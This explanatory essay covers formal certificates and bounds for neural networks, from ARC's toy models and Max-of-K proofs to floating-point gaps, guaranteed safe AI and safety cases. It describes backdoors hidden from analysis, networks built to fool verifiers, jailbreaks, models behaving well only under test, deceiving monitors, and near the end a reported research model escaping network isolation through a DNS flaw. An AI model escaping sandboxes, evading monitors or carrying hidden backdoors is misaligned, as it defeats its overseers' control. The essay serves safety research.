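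The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried this on a collection of tiny trained models, described in its *AlgZoo*. One family consists of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and have to report the position of the second-largest number.

| Weights | Length of sequence | True accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | far more efficient |
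| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no estimate that matches it |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into a few regions and computes a simple linear function in each. ARC checked each region and found that the network errs only in a thin sliver, about one input in 13,000. The surprise of this explanation is about 40 bits. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, comparisons in four regions account for 4, and two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2,048, account for the other 22. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, so it considers the network fully understood. This method is impractical for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially.

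In the 432-weight network, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their design, and they had no way to handle the approximation errors. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

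This is a serious gap for research meant to extend to language models. The Max-of-K transformers have about 8,300 weights, roughly twenty times as many, and compact proofs give useful bounds on them. But the cubic proof doesn't match sampling either, so the comparison doesn't show that proofs work better on trained networks. It suggests that the difficulty depends much more on how tidy the learned algorithm is than on the number of weights.

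### What if the errors are not independent?

A certificate based on a wrong idea about a network is weak but still valid, whereas a heuristic estimate based on the same idea can be too optimistic, with no way to tell from the number alone. The Max-of-K network provides evidence that heuristic estimates would be too optimistic in practice. Its leftover noise is worse than random noise of the same size, so an estimate that assumed random noise would have underestimated the error.

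ARC replies that an estimate can become reliable after a thorough enough search for structure, much as people trust a scientific explanation after many failed attempts to find fault with it. ARC would use surprise accounting to judge when the search is complete. So far it has completed the search only for trained networks with at most a few dozen weights, and it is less sure about the 32-weight network than about the smallest.

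Estimation is harder when a network is designed to mislead. Someone could train in a backdoor and arrange the weights so that no practical analysis of them reveals it. An estimator that assumes no structure by default would then miss the backdoor. ARC proposes building the explanation during training, so that it records how each structure arose, including any backdoor. ARC expects this to take about as much computation as the training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues likewise think that estimates for trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably require access to the training process. Developers have that access, unlike customers or regulators who receive only the finished weights.

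Outsiders may also be unable to check the explanation. ARC considers a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is extreme by chance. An explanation built during training can record that this happened, but it can't include a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the claim without one. ARC considers this acceptable because a successful method would still be accurate on average over the randomness of training. That is a weaker assurance than a certificate, which anyone can check for a particular network. Requiring checkable explanations would multiply the estimator's computation by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

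Estimates are hardest to trust when developers train against them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that only make it wrong. A sound bound would still hold, because the true rate can never exceed it, but a heuristic estimate has no such guarantee, so the plan calls for an estimator that is robust to adversarial pressure. In ARC's much more modest published demonstration of training on its estimates, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random one sixteen neurons wide. The network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

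## What must hold for a certificate to apply to a deployed model?

A sound bound remains valid when developers train against it, but it applies only to the function that the theorem describes. That function has one set of weights, runs in exact arithmetic, takes inputs from a stated distribution, and is evaluated by a computable score. The certificate also requires that the argument Q and the program C be correct. A deployed model can violate any of these assumptions.

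### Changes to the weights

In the Max-of-K study, Q covers every network of the given architecture, but the bound b = C(M) holds only for the weights on which C was run. If a developer later fine-tunes the network, the certificate still applies only to the old weights.

For Max-of-K this is easy to fix, because running C on the new weights takes only about 34 million operations. The new bound may be much lower even if the new network is more accurate, since fine-tuning can change the algorithm that C relies on. If the developer adds a layer, Q no longer applies, and someone has to write a new argument. With a crosscoder certificate for a language model, each update would require running the new model on the whole dataset again and probably retraining the crosscoder.

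Quantisation also changes the weights. To fit a model on a phone or laptop, developers often round each weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts and its copy with 34.8%. In a different test, which supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 18.0% of cases and its copy in 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change, and another 4-bit format changed neither Llama nor Qwen. A prover therefore has no standard correction to apply to the original's bound, and each copy needs its own certificate.

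At most 35% of replies from copies with 8 bits per weight matched the original model's word for word, but Kaya found no significant change in how often the replies were harmful. Average behaviour can therefore stay stable while individual outputs change.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Q treats weights and intermediate results as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if we add the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

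Rounding affects both C's calculation and the network's own answers. Gross and colleagues state what would close this gap. Let ε be a proven limit on the difference between C's result in exact arithmetic and in floating-point arithmetic. Let ε′ be a proven limit on the same difference for the network's true average score. Then

average score of the floating-point network ≥ b − ε − ε′

If ε were 0.001 and ε′ were 0.002, for example, the cubic proof's 95.31% would become 95.01%.

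Small values of ε and ε′ may be hard to prove for accuracy, because a tiny rounding error can flip one of C's tests, and a single test may decide whether thousands of sequences count as correct. If the total rounding error can shift a logit gap by at most δ, the prover can avoid this problem by having C count an input as correct only if the right logit leads by more than δ. Rounding doesn't cause such jumps in log-loss, since shifting every logit gap by at most δ changes the loss by at most δ.

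When a Max-of-K network attends only to the maximum token, that token's logit is usually at least 7 higher than any other, so rounding in 32-bit arithmetic probably matters only for a few nearly tied sequences. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can prove this.

A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic can be false for a network that rounds its calculations, as Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He examined a formally verified program that certifies the local robustness of image classifiers. The program calculates with exact fractions and assumes that the network does too. For ordinary networks, he found false certificates only for changes to the image of about a millionth or less. He then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the next layer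 to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 3.14159 and subtracting it again gives 3.125. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual limit on changes. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within the limit that the network classifies differently.

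Murray's method bounds the rounding error separately and adds that bound to the required margin. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most of his networks. But it requires the network's non-linear functions to act on each number separately and involve no rounding, which rules out the softmax in a transformer. For a large language model, rounding would be another source of structureless error.

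An attacker can also exploit the gap between exact arithmetic and the computer's arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect which arithmetic is in use. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a few neurons that compute it can act as a switch. The network then behaves well in exact arithmetic but misclassifies most inputs on the targeted computer. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. The proofs were correct, but they described a different function from the one the computer ran.

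### Hardware and batching

The deployed function may differ from one request to the next. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which a language model with 235 billion weights answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

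The number format matters too. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models on the same hardware in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of the prompts led to different outputs. The outputs diverged where the top two logits were almost equal. For one small model, the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16 in 30 of 59 cases, so a theorem about such a model must also state which answer counts in a tie.

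These differences can affect measured accuracy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a reasoning model on a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only about 1 point.

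The effect on refusals seems to be small. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) reviewed by hand 63 apparent changes in behaviour between batch conditions and judged 17 to be real, which implies that real changes occur at a rate of about 0.16%. This suggests that ε′ might be small for a bound on average refusal behaviour, but a certificate would still need a proven limit on ε′.

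One remedy is to make the server always add numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab tested software that does this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the software increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown in one case, where a single request that needed reproducible output cut the whole batch's speed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. The prover could instead allow for every order the server might use, but this makes δ larger. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that is sound when the order varies unpredictably. A statistical test of the running service includes all these effects without the need to model them.

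### Errors in the argument or the program

If Q contains a mistake, C may return too high a number for every network, with no sign of the error in its output. A proof assistant would catch logical errors, but it can't check whether the definitions match the deployed system, as the false certificates from the formally verified program show.

C can also have bugs even if Q is right. Murray checked his theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but he did not verify the separate Python program that produces his certificates. A verifier's own rounding can also make it unsound. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point error to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that always rounds in the more pessimistic direction. This rounding accounts for ε but not ε′,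 and users can switch it off to save time.

For sequences of four numbers, one can compare C's result with the brute-force accuracy. A bound above the true accuracy would reveal a bug, but a bug that raised the bound from 90% to 95% would go unnoticed if the true accuracy were higher than 95%. This check isn't available for larger networks, so it would be sensible to have a second program written independently, based on the same Q.

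### What an average bound leaves open

Even if all these assumptions hold, an average bound doesn't identify the inputs on which the network fails. The cubic proof's 95.31% bound leaves about 787,000 of the 16,777,216 sequences uncertified, although the network gets only about 13,000 of them wrong.

Someone who wants a wrong answer can choose one of these 13,000 sequences every time, and finding one by random trial takes only about 1,250 attempts on average. If all inputs are equally likely, a bound on average accuracy rules out every failure only if it leaves less than one input uncertified, which here would require a bound above 99.999994%.

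The cubic proof contains more information than its average bound, because C determines which sequences pass. A developer could let the network answer only those sequences, which would guarantee every answer given but reject 4.69% of uniformly random sequences. This is pointless for Max-of-K, where checking whether a sequence passes requires knowing its maximum. It could be useful for tasks where recognising a certified case is easier than finding the answer.

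### When the inputs change

The inputs of a deployed model rarely follow the distribution D in the theorem exactly. Suppose they follow another distribution D′, and no input is more than κ times as likely under D′ as under D. If we add up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the network fails, we get

failure rate under D′ = Σ D′(t) ≤ Σ κ × D(t) = κ × (failure rate under D) ≤ κ(1 − b)

The same argument works for log-loss, since losses are never negative. If the average loss under D is at most B, it is at most κB under D′. For accuracy, the limits are:

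| κ | Failure rate at most, if b = 95.31% | Failure rate at most, if b = 99.92% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 47% | 0.8% |
| 21 | 98% | 1.7% |
| 100 | vacuous | 8% |

At 95.31% accuracy, the limit becomes vacuous once κ exceeds about 21, and not just because the inequality is crude. A network could be wrong on every sequence made up only of numbers from 0 to 28 and still reach 95.31%, because these are only 4.2% of all sequences. If users entered only such sequences, each would be about 24 times as likely as under D, and that network would fail every time.

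For long texts, κ can become very large even if each token's probability changes little. In a 1,000-token text, if each token's probability given the preceding tokens can increase by a factor of up to 1.01, κ can reach 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. The original failure rate would then have to be below one in 21,000 for the limit to be useful.

If D′ includes inputs that D excludes, no κ is large enough. This is a serious problem for theorems about a finite dataset, because every text outside the dataset has probability zero under D. If new inputs are rare, a different inequality can bound the failure rate. For example, if 2% of the inputs are new and the rest follow D, the failure rate is at most 2% + 98% × (1 − b), or 6.6% for b = 95.31%.

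### Reweighting the proof

Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs divide the inputs into regions and bound performance on each region separately. If the distribution changes, the prover only has to reweight the regions. They conclude that they can bound accuracy for any distribution over valid sequences.

If the prover knows D′, this is much better than the limit κ(1 − b), but the weights have to be fine-grained enough. In the earlier example with a maximum of 40 and a query token of 7, C certified 4,332 of 4,800 sequences, or 90%. The other 468 all contain at least one of two tokens that failed the test. If those tokens became more common, the 90% would no longer hold for this region, and the prover would have to add up the new probabilities of the individual certified sequences.

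The reweighted bound is sound, but it can be weak, as with the toy classifier. Gross and colleagues warn that if D′ is far from uniform, the proof may have devoted too little computation to the inputs that D′ weights heavily. The network may also perform worse on those inputs. The Max-of-K networks, for instance, can't reliably copy numbers below about 7, so if users enter only those numbers, even a perfect proof would probably give a low bound.

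Reweighting also requires knowing D′, and nobody can write D′ down for natural text. Gross and colleagues suggest choosing a very broad D that covers the possibilities, but the average over that D is open to the same objections as before. Against an adversary, the relevant distribution puts all its weight on the worst input, so the bound is zero unless C certifies every input.

### From single answers to whole systems

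For a chat model, unlike for Max-of-K, someone has to write a program that grades each reply, and the theorem is about that program's grades. If the program passes a bad reply on at most 5% of inputs, a proof that at least 99% of replies pass still allows up to 6% to be bad.

An accuracy bound applies to the most probable answer, but chat systems usually sample their tokens. With 64 possible answers, the most probable one may have a probability barely above 1/64, so a network with a certified accuracy of 95.31% might give the right answer only 1.5% of the time when it samples. A bound on log-loss is more useful here. If the average loss is at most B, a sampled answer is right with probability at least e^(−B) (by Jensen's inequality), or 99% for B = 0.01, provided that the system samples from the network's unmodified probabilities.

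These guarantees apply to a single token, but a reply may have a thousand. If each token is acceptable with probability 99.9%, whatever came before it, the whole reply is acceptable with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The model's earlier output also becomes part of its input, so one unusual token can lead to text that was rare or absent in D. A theorem about predicting the next token in human-written text doesn't cover text the model generated itself.

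**Tool use.** When a model can search the web or run programs, part of its input comes from pages and files that other people control. The system's behaviour also depends on software outside M. Certifying the whole system would require an exact description of that software and of everything it might return. This means changing the theorem, whereas fine-tuning that leaves the architecture unchanged only requires running C again.

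A guarantee that holds for every possible input would still apply when users and tools supply the model's inputs. Suppose someone proved that no token sequence the model accepts makes it assign a probability above one in a million to a token that starts a payment. The chance of that token starting a payment within 10,000 sampled tokens would then be at most 1%, whatever users write and tools return. A bound on an average over inputs gives no such guarantee, because the conversation determines which inputs the model receives.

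## Can a bound on loss show that a model is safe?

A bound on average loss can't show that a model is safe, even if the bound is exact. Log-loss measures how well a model predicts the right answer across a whole distribution of inputs, while safety often depends on a few inputs and on what happens after the model acts. A proof could bound a measure of harm instead, but someone would first have to define harm as exactly as we can define "the largest of four integers".

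### Two models with the same loss

Suppose an office assistant answers each request with one action, and each request has exactly one right action. One request in 100,000 comes from a fraudster who asks for the company's savings. For that request, the right action is to refuse and the harmful one is to pay.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right action, ordinary requests | 99.005% | 99.012% |
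| Probability of refusing the fraudster | 99.005% | 0.1% |
| Probability of paying the fraudster | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| Average log-loss | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |

Model B has a loss of 6.9 nats on the fraudster's request, but this adds only 0.00007 nats to its average loss, and a slightly lower loss on ordinary requests offsets it. Even a brute-force proof would therefore certify the same average loss for both models. At 1,000 requests a day, Model B would pay a fraudster about once every hundred days, and Model A about once every 270,000 years.

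A model can be safe without having a low loss. For example, a model that refuses every request has a very high loss but never pays anyone. If a model is trained to predict human text, the correct prediction can itself be harmful, such as a convincing continuation of a scam email.

OpenAI has proposed using low loss as a sign that a model needs more safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a limit. The main measure would be perplexity, which is e to the power of the average log-loss in nats. An upper bound on loss would only show that a model has at least a certain capability. Certifying that a model stays below a limit would require a lower bound on its loss. OpenAI's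 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so even a lower bound would not account for all of a model's capability.

### Weighting the harmful action

We can distinguish the two models by adding a million times the probability of the harmful action to the log-loss. Model A's average barely changes, from 0.01 to 0.01001, while Model B's rises to about 10. A proof that a model's average on this score is at most 0.02 would limit harmful payments to one in 50 million requests, and the probability of paying on a fraudster's request to 0.2%.

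Such a proof is much harder to obtain. Wherever C can't determine what the model does, it has to assume that the model incurs the penalty. The cubic Max-of-K proof leaves 4.7% of the inputs uncertified, and the same share here would add about 47,000 to the bound. For the bound to reach 0.02, C could leave at most one request in 50 million undetermined, so the theorem is in effect about every input. Gross tells Filan that his group could prove statements such as "no input does this" or "at most n inputs do" without changing its strategy, but that the bounds might be much worse.

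C also needs a rule that identifies the harmful payments. In the example, we stipulated which requests were fraudulent. In practice, a fraudulent invoice may match a genuine one word for word and differ only in that nobody delivered the goods. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specifications about a model's outputs from specifications about the outcomes of those outputs. The second kind requires a description of the world in which the model acts.

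There are several possible ways to define harm for a safety proof, but each has a problem. One could require that the model never do anything it believes to be harmful, but the proof would then depend on a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. One could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of fraud reports, but a capable system trained to lower that number might do so by making fraud harder to report. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. One could also learn the definition from people's choices, but the same choices usually fit several definitions. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may dislike the taste of coffee or want less caffeine, and these explanations predict different choices about decaffeinated coffee.

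The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, an engineer can state that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't, relative to the world model. For the office assistant, the world model would give the probability that a request is fraudulent, and the specification would limit how often the assistant pays fraudulent ones.

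"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Improvised testing is level 1, strong guarantees need at least level 8, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9. A Max-of-K certificate is such a bound, so it would count as level 9. It doesn't need a world model, because the right answer depends only on the input. Louis Jaburi, who worked on the permutation networks, has presented Gross and colleagues' approach in a seminar series on guaranteed safe AI.

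The main argument for proof is that testing misses failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. A model might also behave well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than proof, since engineers estimate the loads on a bridge and add a safety margin.

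Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 to extend the proofs down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their chips. Larger verified systems would combine verified sensors, memory and processors. AI systems would search for the proofs, and a checker of a few hundred lines of code would confirm them. Where possible, ordinary programs distilled from neural networks would replace the networks, much as Gross suggests for complicated systems.

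One of their nearer-term examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine makes no sequence on a given list, because that is a property of its software and hardware. Proving that it makes no harmful sequence would also require proving which sequences are harmful, which is a question of biology.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

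Critics doubt that a bound on loss can show that a model is safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what biological specifications require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Others object that existing proofs are about programs, not their effects. For example, NASA engineers used formal methods to check part of the computer design that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain design errors, but it didn't prove that the landing would succeed.

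Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, if the model is wrong with probability at most one in 10,000 at each step, a guarantee over 1,000 steps still holds with probability at least 90%. But over 10,000 steps that minimum falls to 37%, and someone has to justify the figure of one in 10,000.

They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can plan reliably in the real world, so an accurate enough world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works and can do so without a complete world model, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan.

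Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps anyone who has to review a system. But the guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true, and the public may not notice that condition.

Recent events at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) give some support to both sides. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities (ARIA, 2025). Ammann reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million budgeted for that part went to tools for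 AI-written proofs instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where formal methods already have a track record. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann expects that as AI makes such proofs much easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. The critics similarly object that AI will help with proofs sooner than with models of the world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also still lists an active project, led from Oxford, on formally certifying AI agents themselves.

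### Grading explanations of a network

Gross tells Filan that his project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way to measure how well people understand them. Average loss is a poor measure of safety, but that doesn't matter when the goal is to measure understanding.

Researchers have shown that the measure works on small networks. For instance, it distinguishes the permutation networks that fit the proposed description from those that don't. Gross advises interpretability researchers to focus on the non-linear parts of a network, because those have been the hardest to compress.

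A good bound is more informative about an explanation than a poor one, because a clumsy proof can give a poor bound even when the explanation is good. For example, different proofs based on the same description of the QK circuit gave different bounds.

**Automated interpretability.** Gross also wants to use the grade as a target for AI systems that explain other models. He contrasts this with OpenAI's early work, in which one language model labeled another's neurons and it is hard to tell how far to trust the labels.

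This is still a proposal. If an AI system wrote the argument Q, a proof assistant would have to check it, because otherwise the system could raise its grade by hiding an error in it.

The grade can also miss failures that matter for safety. If an AI system has to explain Model B and is graded on the accuracy it can certify, it can leave out the fraudster's request without lowering its grade, because C counts an unexplained input as a failure and Model B fails on that input anyway. Training on this grade would not reward the system for discovering that the model pays fraudsters. Training on the weighted score would, but someone has to specify the harm in advance.

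### Certifying a controller

Proofs have come closest to establishing safety for small networks that control physical systems. For example, suppose a verifier proves that whenever a room is between 0.1 and 10 degrees from the target temperature, a neural thermostat's correction is between 20% and 180% of the current error. Each correction then leaves at most 80% of the previous error, so a room that starts 10 degrees off will be within 0.1 degrees of the target after at most 21 steps.

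The proof works because one quantity, the distance from the target, falls at every step. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, they can train a second neural network to supply one, and a verifier then only has to check that it falls. Ammann calls these networks neural certificates and hopes to use them for systems such as power grids.

Verifiers have proved properties of collision-avoidance networks and of small controllers with up to six inputs. Controllers are well suited to proof because they have few inputs and an engineer can write down what counts as safe. The guarantee still depends on a world model. In the thermostat example, the world model assumes that the room's temperature changes by exactly the correction, which is false if somebody opens a window.

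The proofs for guardrail classifiers fall short of this, because they describe regions of vectors instead of harmful texts.

### Certifying a general-purpose model

Nobody has certified the safety of a whole general-purpose model. The crosscoder approach comes closest, but it bounds only the loss. Even if it were extended to an entire, much larger model, someone would still have to write the specification and the world model.

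Dalrymple and colleagues' examples show how much that involves. For an AI system that diagnoses diseases, they propose a world model of the human body and its environment, and a specification that requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments. For comparison, a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 petabytes. A useful world model could be far coarser, but the guarantee would then have to allow for more uncertainty. A household robot, another of their examples, would need a model of the people around it.

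A developer could try to prove narrower properties, such as that a model never outputs any of twenty specific strings, or the earlier example about the token that starts a payment. These properties require no model of the world and are specific enough to prove in principle, but no existing method can prove them for a large model over all inputs. They would also leave out most of what people mean by safety. For example, a model that can't output a dangerous recipe word for word may still be able to paraphrase it.

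### What could a safety case take from a bound?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case doesn't require a proof of every claim, so a bound on one component could be part of the evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

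The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists recommendations that developers check training data for flaws that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already in use. None of these measures is a mathematical bound on what a model does.

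Other lab rules also rely on tests and judgement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on risk-management standards such as ISO 42001. Anthropic plans to review a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with its published principles for its models. Under an earlier version of its policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic was to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. A bound could be evidence for such a case, but these rules don't require a bound.

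A certificate for the model would be hard to use in a safety case about training, because training changes the weights. If a run updates them 10,000 times, the developer needs 10,000 certificates or a theorem that holds for every set of weights the run might produce. The software that contains the model is a better subject for proof because it stays the same while the model changes.

The monitors are another candidate for verification. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If such a classifier is small, a verifier could bound its output on a defined set of the model's internal vectors. The developer would still have to show that harmful actions produce vectors in that set and continue to do so as training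 proceeds.

A safety case would then combine the bounds. Suppose a sandbox fails in at most one of 1,000 escape attempts, and a monitor misses at most one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, both occur in at most one attempt in 100,000. Without independence, the developer can claim only a bound of one in 1,000. Independence is doubtful because a model capable enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better at deceiving the monitor. A certificate for either component can't establish that their failures are independent.

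### A failure outside the theorem

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI got around its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. It used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. InfoCom reports that one agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

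A bound on the loss over a fixed list of inputs doesn't describe this kind of failure, so the model could have escaped even if every statement in its certificate remained true. Looking up an internet name is an ordinary action, and it was harmful here only because the model was supposed to be isolated and the network had a flaw. The theorem also wouldn't cover a chatbot's replies, because they would lie outside the list.

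A proof about the cluster's network would have been more relevant. The property "No data leaves this cluster except to these addresses" depends on software and settings, not on the model's weights. But the proof would have helped only if the person who wrote the specification had counted a DNS lookup as data leaving the cluster.
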